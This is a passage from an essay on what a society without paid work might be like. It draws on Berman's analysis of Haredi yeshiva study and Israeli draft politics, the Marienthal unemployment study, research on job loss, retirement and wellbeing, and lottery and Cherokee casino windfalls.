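Love of learning cannot be the whole explanation either, because Haredi men elsewhere seldom study full time past their mid-twenties. In Montreal's Hasidic community, only 6% of men over 25 studied full time.

Berman argues that years without a wage help the Haredi community identify its committed members, because only a committed man would accept them. Haredim find each other jobs and spouses, lend money without interest and look after the sick. The community needs a way to identify committed members because this help also attracts people who would take it and give little back.

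Suppose that belonging to the community is worth 300,000 shekels to a committed man and 200,000 to a half-hearted one, and that each year of study costs 50,000 shekels in lost pay. If the community expects five years of study, the cost is 250,000, so the committed man joins and the half-hearted one stays away. If the state then pays students 25,000 shekels a year, five years cost only 125,000, and the half-hearted man joins too. To keep him out, the community has to expect nine years, which cost 225,000 after the subsidy. The state spends 225,000 shekels on the committed man, who ends up only 25,000 better off and works four fewer years.

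Berman tested the idea on a change in Israeli politics. In 1984, Haredim whose families came from Arab countries formed their own party, Shas, which soon won much more public money for their schools and yeshivas. The share of men in this group who studied full time rose by 16 percentage points between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, twice as much as among Haredim of European origin. Fertility among the Haredim from Arab countries rose from 4.6 children per woman to 6.6, while it fell among other Israelis, including Muslims, who received the same child allowances.

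The comparison is good evidence that subsidies mattered, but Shas also led a religious revival, which could have encouraged study and large families even without the subsidies. At a conference, the economist Yoram Weiss also objected that by the time a man is 40, his neighbors know well how committed he is. Berman replied that students say nobody has tested them until they leave, and that fathers of that age need the community's help to buy apartments for their children.

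Later events support Berman's view of incentives. After Israel cut child allowances in the early 2000s, the share of Haredi men with jobs rose from about a third in 2002 to 52% in 2015. It has barely moved since, and Cahaner and Malach think increased state support for students is a likely reason. Researchers cited by Ynet blame the stall partly on efforts to conscript Haredi men who had taken jobs.

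Berman also warned that the system was close to bankruptcy because the Haredi population would double every 16 to 18 years. The population has grown about fivefold since 1995, according to estimates that use different definitions. The system has survived, as more Haredi women and men took jobs and taxpayers continued to fund it.

Some proposals would pay people for approved activities, such as study or volunteering, once jobs are scarce. Berman's model implies that groups that control who qualifies could then demand ever more of their members. He recommends payments that depend only on income or number of children, because these do not make joining a particular group more attractive.

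### Who serves and who pays

Other Israelis have long resented the exemption, and the war that began in October 2023 made it much more costly. Reservists have left their jobs for repeated tours of duty. The Bank of Israel estimated in December 2025 that each month of service by a reservist aged about 30 costs the economy 38,000 shekels (roughly $12,000), while drafting a young Haredi man costs very little because he usually has no job to leave. An extra 20,000 Haredi conscripts would save at least 9 billion shekels a year, or 0.4% of national output.

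In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for exempting yeshiva students from the draft. Parliament responded in July 2026 with a law that froze arrests and investigations of those who failed to report. Nine judges unanimously struck it down in September (Baruch, 2026, *Supreme Court unanimously strikes down law freezing arrests of haredi draft evaders*).

The government has also begun to withdraw money. Under new rules for 2026–27, a family loses its daycare subsidy if the father is evading the draft, even if the mother has a job, according to Israel National News' *Daycare subsidy battle returns to Supreme Court* (2026). Many of these families live on the mother's wage, and losing the subsidy leaves them with less of it. A group petitioning the Supreme Court against the rules argues that they harm young children and working mothers.

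Neither side won a majority in Israel's election of October 27, 2026. Gadi Eisenkot, a former military commander who had appealed to secular and liberal voters, then asked the Haredi parties to help him form a government (The New Indian Express, *Israel opposition touts progress ousting Netanyahu after U-turn on ultra-Orthodox*, 2026). One of those parties demanded a blanket draft exemption for students (Israel National News, *Draft deadlock as Eisenkot’s deadline nears*, 2026). On December 3, Eisenkot's negotiators presented a framework that would exempt all students, and some of his own lawmakers called it "spitting in the faces of those who serve" (i24NEWS, *Eisenkot’s conscription deal sparks Yashar backlash over sweeping exemptions*, 2026).

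Haredi students are an exception to the theory that people lose political power when a state does not need their work. They supply few workers and hardly any soldiers, yet they win large concessions because they vote as a bloc and their parties often decide who governs. The two main Haredi parties won 14.1% of the vote in 2022, up from 8.2% in 1992. But their influence depends on a parliament where small parties hold the balance of power, and on other people to work and serve in the army. The burden on those people is growing, and All Israel News cites a projection that Haredim will make up 24.4% of Israelis by 2050 and 40% of those eligible for military service.

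### Respect or money

Collier adds a group that did have jobs, the working-class Italian Americans of Boston's West End, whom the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among in 1957 and 1958. They worked just enough to support themselves and cared little about their jobs. Their lives centered on a small circle of relatives and old friends who met most evenings to talk. They distrusted outsiders and mocked boys who did too well at school. When the city decided to demolish the neighborhood, they failed to organize against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

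The West End shows that a community can be warm and stifling even when everyone earns a wage. That supports Collier's view that what matters is where people get their respect. But Gans also thought the West Enders' distrust was mostly a reasonable response to insecure jobs and exploitative bosses. They relied on relatives because they could not rely on wages, much as Haredi families rely on one another. In each of Collier's cases, and in Berman's, people needed the group for money or security as well as for esteem.

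An unconditional income would reduce that need. Berman argues that generous welfare states in Western Europe have weakened religious groups' hold on voters, because people who can get help from the state have less need for a group that demands obedience in return. By Smith's reasoning, friendship should also be freer when nobody needs friends in order to eat, whether the money comes from a wage or a basic income. Collier could reply that people would still need to belong somewhere. The history of the groups in this section can't settle the question, because none of them had an income independent of a husband, patron, community or employer.

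These groups also differ from a whole society because people could leave them. Ambitious West Enders moved to the suburbs, nobles who disliked the court could stay on their estates, and dissatisfied homemakers could look for jobs. The people who remained were probably more content and more conformist than a random sample. If almost nobody had paid work, people who disliked that life could not leave it for a job. They might be unhappier than anyone in these studies, or numerous enough to change the rules.

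## Field studies and surveys of unemployed and retired people

Courtiers, homemakers and Haredi scholars had a role that other people recognized, paid or not. Most people who lose a job don't have another recognized role. Researchers have studied unemployed people since the 1930s. They have also studied retired people, who do no paid work either but are usually much more content. Comparing the two groups helps to explain what makes life without a job hard.

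### Marienthal

Marienthal was an Austrian village of 1,486 people, about 20 miles from Vienna, that had grown up around a textile mill. The mill closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Two years later, 367 of the village's 478 families had no one in work.

A team from Vienna directed by Paul Lazarsfeld studied the village of Marienthal from late 1931 until May 1932. Marie Jahoda wrote the main text of the resulting book, according to the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria's *The Marienthal Study*. For Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933), the team opened a file on every family and recorded 62 life histories. They also persuaded 80 people to write down how they had spent a day, and about 40 families to list their meals for a week. They did not want any team member to be there merely as an observer, so they also handed out clothes, ran a free clinic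 and taught dressmaking.

Unemployed families received an average of 1.40 schillings a day for each adult man, with a woman counting as 0.8 of a man and a young child as 0.6. That was about a quarter of normal wages. More than half of the families who kept food records ate meat only once a week, and most of the meat was horse. Regular relief ran out after 20 to 30 weeks, and the emergency assistance that followed eventually ran out too. Anyone who did any work for pay lost their claim. The authorities cut off a woman who delivered milk in return for some of it and a man who had earned a little by playing the mouth organ.

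The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Borrowing from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for loans and recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, despite a cheap rate for the unemployed, while a lighter paper that cost more than twice as much lost only 27%. The athletic club lost half its members and the glee club 62%. Organizations that saved people money did better. The cycling club, which helped members insure their bicycles, kept its numbers, and a cremation society grew by 19%.

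One of the researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so the team timed them from a hidden spot behind a window. Two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice. More than half of those who kept going walked at two miles an hour, while most of the women walked at three. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. When the men filled in their time sheets, they could account for very little of the day. One of them listed an hour for waking his sons, and for the hour from ten to eleven he wrote "in the meantime midday comes around".

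Jahoda and colleagues described the women as unpaid, not unemployed, because housework still filled their day. Nearly all of them still wanted to return to the mill, even though they had worked eight hours a day there before starting on the housework. They insisted that money was not the only reason. One said that a person shut up at home "isn't really alive".

The researchers sorted the hundred families most in need of help by how they were coping:

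| Response | What the researchers saw | Families | Monthly income per adult man or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | Plans, hopes, still looking for work | 16 | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | Orderly home, no plans, few wants | 48 | 30 schillings |
| In despair | Orderly home, no hope | 11 | 25 schillings |
| Apathetic | Neglected home and children, no effort | 25 | 19 schillings |

The researchers estimated that 23% of the village's families were unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% broken, meaning either in despair or apathetic. The most energetic people had probably already left. About sixty had emigrated since 1930, most of them under forty.

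Poverty, shown by the incomes in the last column, is the main difficulty in applying Marienthal to a rich society without paid work. The families with the least money coped worst, and Jahoda and colleagues thought they could almost calculate the point at which falling relief would push a family into the next category down. Coping badly may also have made families poorer, since a household that stopped coping could lose its relief. The villagers lost three-quarters of their income along with their work, and the rules penalized them for taking the small jobs that might have filled their days. But poverty does not explain everything, since people also stopped reading library books, which were free.

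The villagers recovered somewhat after the initial shock, when many thought they were about to starve. The theater club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, and the wrestling and soccer clubs closed and then started again.

Mass unemployment made workers in Marienthal tired of politics, though many socialists had expected it to make them rebellious. Hostility became more personal. Anonymous letters accusing neighbors of working while on relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the later ones were unfounded. If rulers build welfare states because they fear revolt, as Eibl and Hertog argue, they would have had little reason to build one for these people.

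The children's essays are relevant to the test of succession. The Christmas presents that the village's schoolchildren wanted cost 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 for children in neighboring villages. Almost a third of the village's children wrote in the conditional, beginning with phrases like "If my parents weren't out of work". When the researchers offered a prize for an essay on "How I see my future", only fifteen young people entered. The five apprentices among them had specific career plans, while the others wrote about socialism or world revolution rather than their own lives.

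### What a job gives besides pay

Jahoda later worked out what the villagers had lost besides their wages. She concluded that a job has one intended purpose, earning a living, and five unintended effects, known as the latent functions of work.

Each of the five things Jahoda thought a job provides has a counterpart in Marienthal. A job structures the day, and the men who lost theirs also lost track of time. It brings people into contact with others outside the family, which the women missed. It involves people in a shared purpose, and the villagers' interest in politics and clubs declined when they lost their jobs. It gives people status and an identity, and when the time sheets asked for an occupation, 52% of the men wrote only "unemployed". A job also makes people do something regularly, whether they feel like it or not. Jahoda accepted that people could get these things elsewhere, but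 thought that no other institution in a modern society routinely provided all of them to so many people.

The psychologist David Fryer disagreed with Jahoda, arguing that unemployed people suffer mainly because they are short of money, which limits what they can do and makes it impossible to plan. The evidence from Marienthal fits his account about as well as it fits hers. One man there wrote 130 job applications in the early months of his unemployment and none in 1932, when he worried more about the cost of postage.

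*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a direct comparison of the two theories. Creed and Macintyre surveyed unemployed Australians and found that financial strain was the strongest predictor of poor wellbeing. Lack of status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but lack of social contact and regular activity did not. They surveyed people only once, so they cannot rule out that depression makes people see less structure and purpose in their lives. The German psychologists Karsten Paul and Bernad Batinic found in 2010 that employed people, even those in unskilled manual work, reported more of the latent benefits than people without jobs.

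Jahoda's theory is weakest on social contact. European surveys cited by Chan and colleagues suggest that unemployed people do not necessarily see their friends and relatives less, and some see them more. They go to fewer clubs and paid outings, but mostly because they cannot afford them.

On this evidence, a generous payment to everyone would remove the largest cause of distress among unemployed people and keep the clubs going. It would do less to fill their days, and its effect on their status would depend on what others thought of people who lived on it.

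### Places that lost their industry

Austria as a whole was in crisis when Marienthal lost its mill, but American researchers have since studied places that lost their industry while much of the country was doing well.

In *When Work Disappears* (1996), the sociologist William Julius Wilson described Chicago neighborhoods where most men had no job. The city lost 60% of its manufacturing jobs between 1967 and 1987. In three neighborhoods of its historic Black Belt, 69% of men had a job in a typical week in 1950 and only 37% in 1990. North Lawndale, on the West Side, once had two large plants nearby, Western Electric with 43,000 workers and International Harvester with 14,000. By the mid-1980s its 66,000 residents had one bank, one supermarket and 99 licensed bars and liquor stores.

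Wilson argued that joblessness harms a neighborhood more than poverty does. In 1950 the residents of these neighborhoods were also poor, but most of the men worked, and the area supported shops, churches and clubs. He thought that without regular work people's daily lives lost their organization, much as Jahoda had seen in Marienthal, and that children grew up without seeing adults plan their time around a job. Mark Testa and colleagues, working on the same project, found that employed inner-city fathers were about twice as likely as jobless ones to marry the mother of their first child.

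These neighborhoods also lost many better-off black families, who moved out once they could, so the residents of 1990 were not a representative sample of the community of 1950. Wilson himself considered this departure an important part of the explanation. The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton gave more weight to racial segregation, which concentrated the effects of any economic setback in a few places.

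The surge in Chinese imports after 1990 gives economists better evidence about cause and effect, because it hit some places much harder than others for reasons that had little to do with the people living there. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labor markets according to how much their industries competed with China. In a 2013 paper, they estimated that each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job by about 0.6 percentage points. It also reduced wage income by roughly $550 a year per working-age adult, while government benefits rose by only about $58 per person. With Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they later estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011.

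Import competition stopped growing in about 2010, but in 2019 the places most exposed to it still had lower employment and incomes than they would have had without it. People had mostly not moved away or found other work nearby.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson borrowed Wilson's title for a 2019 paper on families. Where imports lowered men's earnings relative to women's, fewer young women married or had children, and more children lived in poor households with a single parent. More young men were neither working nor studying, and more died early, partly from drugs and alcohol. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues found a similar pattern in deaths when they compared American manufacturing counties. Five years after a nearby car assembly plant had closed, opioid overdoses killed 8.6 more people per 100,000 each year, 85% more than expected.

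Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Kaveh Majlesi, also found that voters in areas exposed to Chinese imports moved toward the Republican presidential candidate. They calculated that if those imports had grown half as much, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016. The calculation assumes that nothing else about the election would have changed, so it indicates the size of the effect but does not reliably show how the election would have gone.

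A post-work society that shared its income would avoid some of this damage. Shops closed and local tax revenue fell in these towns because benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. Large enough payments would keep customers in the shops. The effect on families is harder to undo with money. If marriage declined because men no longer earned more than women, paying everyone the same amount would not reverse the decline.

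### How much losing a job hurts

Most large surveys measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. In *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), the economists Andrew Clark, Richard Layard and colleagues estimate that unemployment lowers this rating by about 0.7 points, slightly more than losing a partner through separation or death. They also estimate that doubling a person's income raises it by less than 0.2 points, so lost pay can hardly explain the whole drop.

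Mental health also suffers. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies in 2009 and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Part of this gap exists because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. Studies of factory closures avoid this problem because everyone loses their job, whatever their health. In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures were 79% more likely to die that year than similar workers who kept theirs, and still 11% more likely 20 years later, according to a study cited by Chan and colleagues. Denmark has one of the world's more generous welfare systems, so a good safety net does not remove the danger.

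People get used to most misfortunes, at least partly, but their life satisfaction stays low for as long as they are unemployed. Researchers disagree about whether it recovers fully once they find another job. A recent American study with improved methods found no lasting damage, but a later German study using the same methods found damage that lasted at least five years.

Unemployed people tend to think poorly of their lives, but their ordinary days are less bleak. The German economists Andreas Knabe, Steffen Rätzel, Ronnie Schöb and Joachim Weimann asked people how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. The long-term unemployed felt sadder than employed people during the same activities. But most people do not much enjoy work, and the unemployed spent those hours on more pleasant activities, so their average mood over the day was about the same as that of employed people.

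Unemployed Americans in the 2000s spent their time much as the men of Marienthal had, apart from watching television. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis studied American time diaries from 2003 to 2010. Of every ten hours of paid work lost in the recession, about five went to leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about three to cooking, cleaning, repairs and other work at home. Job hunting took about half an hour at most. The rest went to things like child care, education and health. Few people took up anything ambitious, though most expected to be working again before long.

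### When the neighbors are jobless too

Unlike in all these cases, being jobless would be normal in a society without paid work, and several studies suggest that this would help. Clark found in 2003 that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people in Britain was narrower in regions with high unemployment and for people whose partner or other adults at home were out of work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) lists similar results from Germany, Australia and South Africa. It also describes a Swiss study by Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive, who measured the local work ethic by how many people had voted to cut unemployment benefits. Unemployed people were less unhappy where fewer people had voted for the cut.

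The wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people can also narrow because those who still have jobs become more anxious about losing them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that high unemployment nearby sometimes lowers employed people's wellbeing. They also note that the effect of job loss on death rates is larger where local unemployment is high, so unemployment may be easier to bear where it is common without being any less dangerous.

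Marienthal is a difficult case for the optimists because most of its unemployed families were resigned, even though three-quarters of the town's families were out of work. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that these families would have fared worse among working neighbors. Neglect and despair might then have begun at a higher income, because people compare themselves with those around them. The researchers had no partly unemployed town for comparison, but their guess agrees with the later surveys. It implies that the worst time would come when perhaps a third of people had lost their work.

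### Why retirement feels different

Retired people also lose their wages, colleagues and daily routine, and often their health. Yet Chan and colleagues reviewed surveys in which over 90% of American retirees were satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that about 70% felt much the same afterward, about 25% became less happy and then recovered, and about 5% became steadily happier, often because they had left a job they disliked. It identified no group that became permanently less happy, but it included only people who lived at least eight years after retiring.

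Choice explains part of the difference. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to stop working by illness, layoffs or the need to care for someone. Their mental and physical health is worse than that of people who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health.

Another part of the difference is what other people expect. Hetschko and colleagues, a group of German economists, tested this by studying long-term unemployed people who reached the age at which they could draw a pension. The test is unusually clean because their days change little. They have no job before or after, and their income rises by only 6% on average, but nobody expects them to be working any more.

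The data came from an annual survey of thousands of Germans that began in 1984. The economists followed 696 long-term unemployed people and 2,108 employed people who retired and did not intend to work again. The employed rated their lives at 7.2 both before and after retiring, while the long-term unemployed rated theirs at 6.1 before and 6.5 after. After allowing for changes in health, income and family, the gain was about 0.4 points for men who had not been unemployed earlier in their careers and almost nothing for women in the same position. For comparison, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a VoxEU summary by the same economists, puts the average gain from getting married at 0.2.

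After retirement, the former unemployed were still about 0.7 points less satisfied than people who had retired from jobs. But they were also poorer, less healthy and less educated. After allowing for these differences, the economists found that the former unemployed had returned to the satisfaction they reported before losing their jobs. A study across several European countries, cited by Chan and colleagues, found a similar result for mental health. Depression among unemployed people fell by 23% when they passed the early retirement age, with no significant increase in benefits or social activity.

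These results suggest that much of the pain of unemployment comes from breaking the norm that people of working age should work. The researchers explain this with the economic theory of identity, in which people's well-being depends partly on how well they meet the norms of their group. The larger effect for men fits this explanation, since men have faced a stronger expectation to earn. Still, reaching pension age also ends the job search and makes income secure for life, and either could be a relief. Men who had been actively looking for a job gained nearly 0.7 points, according to VoxEU, so part of the benefit was probably that they could stop looking.

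Like a pension, a universal basic income would be secure, and nobody would have to apply for jobs to receive it. But it would not by itself give people in their thirties the sense that they had done enough, as a pension does for someone of 65. Retirement is respected partly because it follows a working life.

Retirement can also harm memory, which satisfaction surveys don't measure. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension rules and found that people who retired earlier did worse on memory tests. Later studies confirmed the effect for the United States and Britain, and it seems to be larger for men. These studies looked at people around 60, and nobody knows whether the effect applies at 30. If it does, that is a problem for a society that still needs people who can check its machines.

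### How much work is enough

If a job's benefits come from having one at all, a few hours of work a week might provide most of them. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a British survey that followed more than 70,000 people of working age from 2009 to 2018. When people who had been unemployed or at home with children took a job of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. Working longer brought no clear further improvement. Men's life satisfaction rose with as little as a day of work a week, but women's rose only with about 20 hours.

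The figure determines how widely the remaining work could be shared. At October's level of employment and the current average week of about 34 hours, sharing all American paid work equally among everyone aged 16 or over would give each person about 20 hours a week. Paid work could therefore shrink by roughly 60% before the average fell to eight hours, and by more if students and pensioners did not want a share. Tabarrok's three-day week looks cautious by comparison, but sharing would not be enough if almost no work were left.

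Kamerāde's evidence is limited because people who take a one-day job are not a random group. Some are recovering from an illness or returning to work after having a child, and might have felt better anyway. They also had the job in Britain, where most people work, so part of the benefit may have come from no longer counting as unemployed. If everyone worked only one day a week, having such a job might matter less, or the norm might adjust to it.

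The benefits of short working hours also seem to depend on pay and job security. *Changes in the Association between European Workers' Employment Conditions and Employee Well-Being*, which compares surveys from 2005, 2010 and 2015, reports that people working under 20 hours a week were less likely to suffer from anxiety and fatigue than people on a normal week. By 2015 that advantage had almost gone, and the paper suggests low pay and insecure contracts as the reasons. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review of mostly European experiments, concludes that cutting the week to 30–35 hours on full pay tends to improve mental health. Most of the experiments covered a narrow range of jobs, and the review calls for longer and larger ones.

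Unpaid work may have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues report that older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week have better health and life satisfaction, and that volunteering for more than two hours adds little. Healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so the true effect is probably smaller than the raw difference. The benefit is greater when volunteers feel appreciated, which agrees with what the rich women in Ostrander's study said about work they suspected nobody needed.

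### Choice, substitutes and norms

Chan and colleagues combine these findings with others on lottery winners, homemakers and citizens of the Gulf states. They conclude that how well people live without a job depends on whether they chose not to have one and keep some control over their lives, whether they can find the benefits of work elsewhere, and what their society expects and provides. On the last point, they cite a study in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets and different attitudes to work. Their main policy conclusion is that cash payments alone would fall well short.

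That conclusion is probably right for the next few years, when many people would still have jobs and others would lose theirs against their will. It is less certain for a society in which hardly anyone works. People there would not have chosen to stop working, which by itself would make them unhappy. But they would not be failing to meet an expectation to work either, and the German study suggests that this matters a lot to people's happiness.

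The study also casts doubt on how much choice matters. Under German law, many of the long-term unemployed had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, and their satisfaction rose anyway. In the published version, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) even found a larger gain among people whose retirement came from outside events. The sample included only people who did not want to go back to work, so it does not prove that compulsion is harmless. But a person can evidently welcome a change they did not choose if it gives them a respectable position, and the same may be true of a whole population.

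The review acknowledges that it selected studies by judgment instead of by a fixed procedure, left out trials of basic income, and relied on evidence from societies in which work is the norm. In a recent poll, two-thirds of Americans said that people need a job to have purpose and dignity. Many who believe this will lose their own sense of purpose and dignity if they lose their jobs, even if later generations think differently.

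More income would not necessarily give people a sense of purpose. Stevenson finds that across countries, life satisfaction rises by about the same amount each time income doubles, and she sees no level at which this stops. On questions about meaning, however, people in rich countries are hardly more likely than people in poor ones to say that they did something interesting the day before or felt proud of something they had done. In the Japanese survey, too, income is linked much more weakly to purpose than to satisfaction.

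Her comparisons are correlational, but they fit the rest of the evidence, in which money explains a large part of the distress of unemployed people and little of what retirees, volunteers and one-day workers seem to gain from having something to do. An automated economy that doubled everyone's income might therefore make people more satisfied with their lives but leave their sense of purpose roughly unchanged, or lower it if nothing replaced their jobs.

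## Windfalls as natural experiments

People who lose a job lose their pay, routine and standing at about the same time, so researchers struggle to tell which loss harms them. A windfall changes only the money. Lottery winners can keep their jobs, and their neighbors still expect them to work. If they cut their hours, it is because they can afford to, and if their lives get better or worse, the money is the likely cause.

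This reasoning works only if the money is unrelated to the characteristics of the people who receive it. Rich people differ from poor people in health, schooling and much else, so a simple comparison between them is misleading. Lotteries solve this problem because they pick winners by chance. It also helps when a tribe or state pays all its members the same amount, whatever they earn, because researchers can compare them with similar people outside the group.

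### Lottery winners in Sweden

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, linked Swedish lottery players to their tax and employment records. People who buy more tickets win more often, so the researchers sorted players into groups within which only luck determined the prize. In one subscription lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 players of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets that month and won no large prize. In a scratch-card lottery, they compared people who had all won a place on a morning television show, where they drew prizes of different sizes.

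The sample covered about 200,000 people of working age, who won roughly $650 million in total. Fewer than 9% of the players won more than $1,400, but almost 1,500 prizes exceeded $140,000. Most of the evidence comes from comparing large prizes with small ones.

Winners cut their earnings modestly but almost immediately, and the effect lasted more than ten years. For every 100 kronor they won, they earned about 1.1 kronor a year less before tax. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced earnings by 5.5% of the average. Winners of that amount worked 1.3 fewer hours a week and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. They were no more likely than others to change employers or occupations, and they earned less from self-employment.

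Some of the scratch-card winners received something close to a generous basic income: 10,000 to 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years. Cesarini and colleagues found that they responded much like winners of a lump sum of the same value. A prize of 20,000 kronor a month for 25 years is worth about 4.7 million kronor today at an interest rate of 2%. At the average response, the winner would earn about 50,000 kronor a year less, roughly a quarter of average earnings in the sample, even though the payment is larger than those earnings. This calculation applies an average response to a prize that few people won, but the researchers found no sign that large prizes have a bigger effect per krona than small ones.

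*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) studies players from two of these lotteries. Statistics Sweden surveyed them in 2016, 5 to 22 years after they had won, and about 3,400 answered. The cover letter did not mention lotteries. Each $100,000 of winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gain did not fade with time. Unemployment lowers the same kind of rating by about 0.7 points, so at this rate it would take a prize of about $1 million to offset it.

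Most of the gain came from winners being happier with their finances. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large and could easily have been zero. This fits Stevenson's finding that income does more for how people rate their lives than for their sense of purpose. Swedish winners still had much of their prize a decade later, contrary to the popular belief that winners squander the money and ruin their lives. Few of them gave up work, so the survey is weak evidence about people who do.

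### Why American winners cut back more

American winners reduced their work much more. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used the tax records of about 90,000 working-age people who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. The records do not show who bought a ticket and lost, so the researchers compared winners with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings had moved in parallel until the earlier group won.

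The average prize was worth about $8,000 a year for life after tax, within the range of many basic income proposals. Winners' own earnings fell by about 11%. An extra $10,000 a year led a household to earn about $5,000 less, pay $1,000 less tax on its earnings and spend $6,000 more.

The best-known Swedish figure is much lower, implying that a young winner gives up 14 cents of earnings for each extra dollar of yearly income, compared with about 52 cents in the United States. Golosov and colleagues found that about half of this gap comes from differences in measurement. The Swedish figure leaves out the winner's spouse, who also works a little less, and it counts earnings after tax, which fall much less than pre-tax earnings because Sweden taxes pay heavily. The table compares the two countries on the same measures.

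| Fall in yearly earnings | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Household, before tax, per $100 won | $1.31 | $2.34 |
| Household, before tax, per extra $1 of yearly income | 33 cents | 52 cents |
| Winner only, before tax, per extra $1 of yearly income | 27 cents | 43 cents |
| Winner only, after tax, per extra $1 of yearly income | 14 cents | 41 cents |

On comparable pre-tax measures, the Swedish response is still about 40% smaller than the American one, and neither team fully explains why. Different methods could explain some of the gap, and pension rules probably explain some too. The Swedish system steers most people to retire at 65, whereas Americans aged 62 to 64 were about five percentage points more likely to leave the labor force for each $100,000 they won. Golosov and colleagues warn against applying one country's estimate to another, and the warning applies even more strongly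 to a society in which nobody expects people to work.

Among American lottery winners, those from the highest-earning quarter gave up 67 cents of earnings per extra dollar, compared with 31 cents in the lowest quarter, but poorer winners were more than twice as likely to stop working altogether. On average, winning $100,000 lowered the chance of having a job by 3.7 percentage points, from 79%, so most winners kept working.

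Those who stayed in work became choosier. With an extra $10,000 a year, they were about 10% more likely to move to an employer that paid less on average, and about 9% less likely to move to one that paid more. Golosov and colleagues suspect that these workers were accepting lower pay for more pleasant work. A few started businesses, but only ones that earned $15,000 a year or less. If people with a secure income mostly choose easier work over no work, a payment to everyone could make unpleasant jobs harder to fill while people still do them.

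A lottery cannot test what would happen if everyone received the same money, because one winner quitting barely affects the economy. If everyone did receive it, employers might have to raise wages to keep their staff, and people would have more to spend in local shops. Payments to whole communities come closer to testing this.

### The Cherokee casino payments

In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, began sharing part of its casino profits equally among its members. Adults received an average of about $6,000 a year, in two installments, whether or not they had a job. A full-time job at the federal minimum wage paid about $10,700 in 1998, so the payments were substantial but would not have supported a family.

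By chance, researchers were already following local children in the Great Smoky Mountains Study, which began in 1993 with 1,420 children aged 9, 11 and 13, of whom 350 were American Indian. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) compared the youngest group, who had six years of the extra income while growing up, with the oldest, who had two. It used neighboring children, whose families received none of this income, to account for changes that affected everyone in the area, including the arrival of casino jobs.

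The parents did not work less. This roughly matches the American lottery study, in which poor households gave up relatively little work, and the new casino may also have made jobs easier to find. Parents and children both reported getting along better, and parents were less likely to use drugs or be arrested.

Children from the poorest households benefited most. In the published version of the study, Akee and colleagues estimated that an extra $4,000 a year gave them one more year of schooling by age 21 and lowered their chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. The samples were small, and the tribe also gave children a direct incentive to finish high school by holding their own shares in trust and releasing them at 18 to graduates and at 21 to everyone else.

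According to *Annual Research Review*, an overview of American research on cash transfers and young people, psychiatric symptoms also fell among Cherokee children whose families the casino lifted out of poverty, but stayed high among those whose families remained poor. As young adults, those whose families had received payments had fewer psychiatric disorders, especially problems with alcohol and cannabis, and the youngest group benefited most.

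The effects may have reached the next generation. *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes* compared the third-grade test scores of American Indian children in three counties with those of their neighbors. Children whose mothers had received the payments for ten more years while growing up scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in mathematics and reading. Akee and other colleagues found in 2020 that children from the poorer families were more likely to vote as adults, although their parents' voting did not change.

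Kuwait's schools might lead one to expect the opposite results. The difference is probably that the Cherokee payments relieved poverty without guaranteeing anyone a career. Cherokee teenagers still needed jobs and had good reason to study for them, so the results cannot show what children would do if those jobs disappeared.

The money also did some harm. Tim Bruckner and colleagues reported in 2011 that accidental deaths among the Cherokee rose in the months when the payments arrived. Smaller, more frequent payments might have prevented some of these deaths.

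### Tribes with different results

Other tribes' experience is more mixed. *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*, a review of many such schemes, describes a study of all Native American nations between 1990 and 2000. Unemployment fell, but the share of people outside the labor force rose. Casino jobs would explain the fall in unemployment, and the payments may have allowed other people to stop looking for work. The review also cites interviews in which tribal members said some young people worked less, though administrative records for one of those communities showed no change.

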